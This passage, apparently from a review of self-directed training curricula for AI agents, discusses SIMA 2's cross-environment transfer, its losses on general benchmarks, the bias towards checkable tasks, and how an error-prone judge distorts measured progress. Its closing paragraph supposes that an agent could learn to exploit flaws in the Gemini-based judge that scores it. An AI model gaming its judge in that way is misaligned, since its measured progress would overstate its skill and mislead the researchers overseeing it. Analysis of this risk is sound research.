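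The numerical scores seem to have had the opposite effect. They estimated how much a team could still gain from a task, and they produced sequences with little variety. Teams trained on these sequences then learned the marine map less well than teams with no earlier training, although the latter's results varied widely. This suggests that a poorly chosen curriculum can leave an agent less able to learn something new, but the scores did not measure learning progress. The comparison used standard training settings. With settings tuned separately for each map, teams with no earlier training beat the video-guided teams on two of the three maps, but the tuning took about 100 times as much experience per map as the whole video-guided curriculum.

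SIMA 2 provides evidence that practice in one kind of environment can improve performance in another. The agent practised in photorealistic city scenes generated by another model, Genie 3, and the researchers then tested it in natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the nature tasks. Both sets mainly involved finding the way to something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom, so they differed more in scenery than in the skills they required.

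The same project also measured abilities unrelated to games. The table shows how the agent's scores changed relative to the original Gemini model, first after learning from recorded gameplay and then after further training with reinforcement learning.

| Subject | After recorded gameplay | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
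| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These losses occurred even though the researchers had mixed some of Gemini's original training data with the gameplay to prevent forgetting. *SIMA 2* describes them as minor, and they came with a large gain on the game tasks, of which the original model completed only 3.2%. But a fall of a quarter or a sixth is considerable for an agent meant to be a generalist. The training tasks at this stage came from people rather than the agent's own task setter, and the researchers report no such scores for the agent after it had practised on its own. The results show that specialised training can weaken a language model's general abilities, but not whether letting the model choose its own tasks makes the losses larger or smaller.

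None of the studies here measured how practising tasks it chose itself affects a language model's unrelated abilities. Chen and colleagues tested their models only on subjects the models had practised, and the Little-Zoo and *StarCraft* agents operated only in their own environments.

### The pull towards checkable tasks

An agent can measure its success rate on a task only if there is a way to check whether it succeeded. Chen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has improved language models most notably where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Success is also easy to check in games with a clear winner. Tasks where success is hard to check, such as comforting a friend or writing a good novel, may never be among those the agent can choose.

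For SIMA 2's reinforcement-learning stage, the researchers used only tasks that a program could check. Commercial games don't usually reveal their internal state, so many of the checks relied on text on the screen and could detect only events that leave a visible sign. To evaluate the agent on tasks with no easy check, the researchers had five people watch each video and judge the result. This covered a wider range of tasks but cost more.

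Even when uncheckable tasks are on the list, an unreliable judge can make progress on them look smaller. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, at random. If the agent's true success rate is *p*, the measured rate is

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

When the agent's true success rate at writing essays rises from 30% to 50%, its measured rate rises only from 38% to 50%. If it makes the same true improvement in mathematics, where the checks are exact, it will measure 20 points of progress there and 12 in essays. An agent that divides its practice in proportion to measured progress would spend 62.5% of it on mathematics, although it was improving equally fast at both.

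A rule that favours half-solved tasks has the opposite weakness. If the agent can't write any acceptable essays, the judge's mistakes would still give it a measured success rate of 20%. The absolute advantage would then be about 0.8, close to the maximum, so the agent would keep choosing essay tasks it can't do. None of these studies mixed exactly checked tasks with unreliably judged ones in a single curriculum, so the strength of either effect is unknown.

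Better automatic judges would let agents train on more kinds of task. Pantè and colleagues note that OMNI-EPIC, a successor to OMNI, found video-language models too unreliable for detecting success. The SIMA 2 researchers got better results with Gemini after adjusting its scoring instructions so that its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. SIMA 2 went from passing fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in *ASKA* to passing all of them, and its average score eventually exceeded that of experienced players.

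However, the same Gemini-based judge supplied both the training rewards and these final scores. If the agent learned to exploit the judge's flaws, its measured progress would rise without an equal gain in skill, and a curriculum that follows measured progress would keep returning it to the tasks where those flaws were easiest to exploit.
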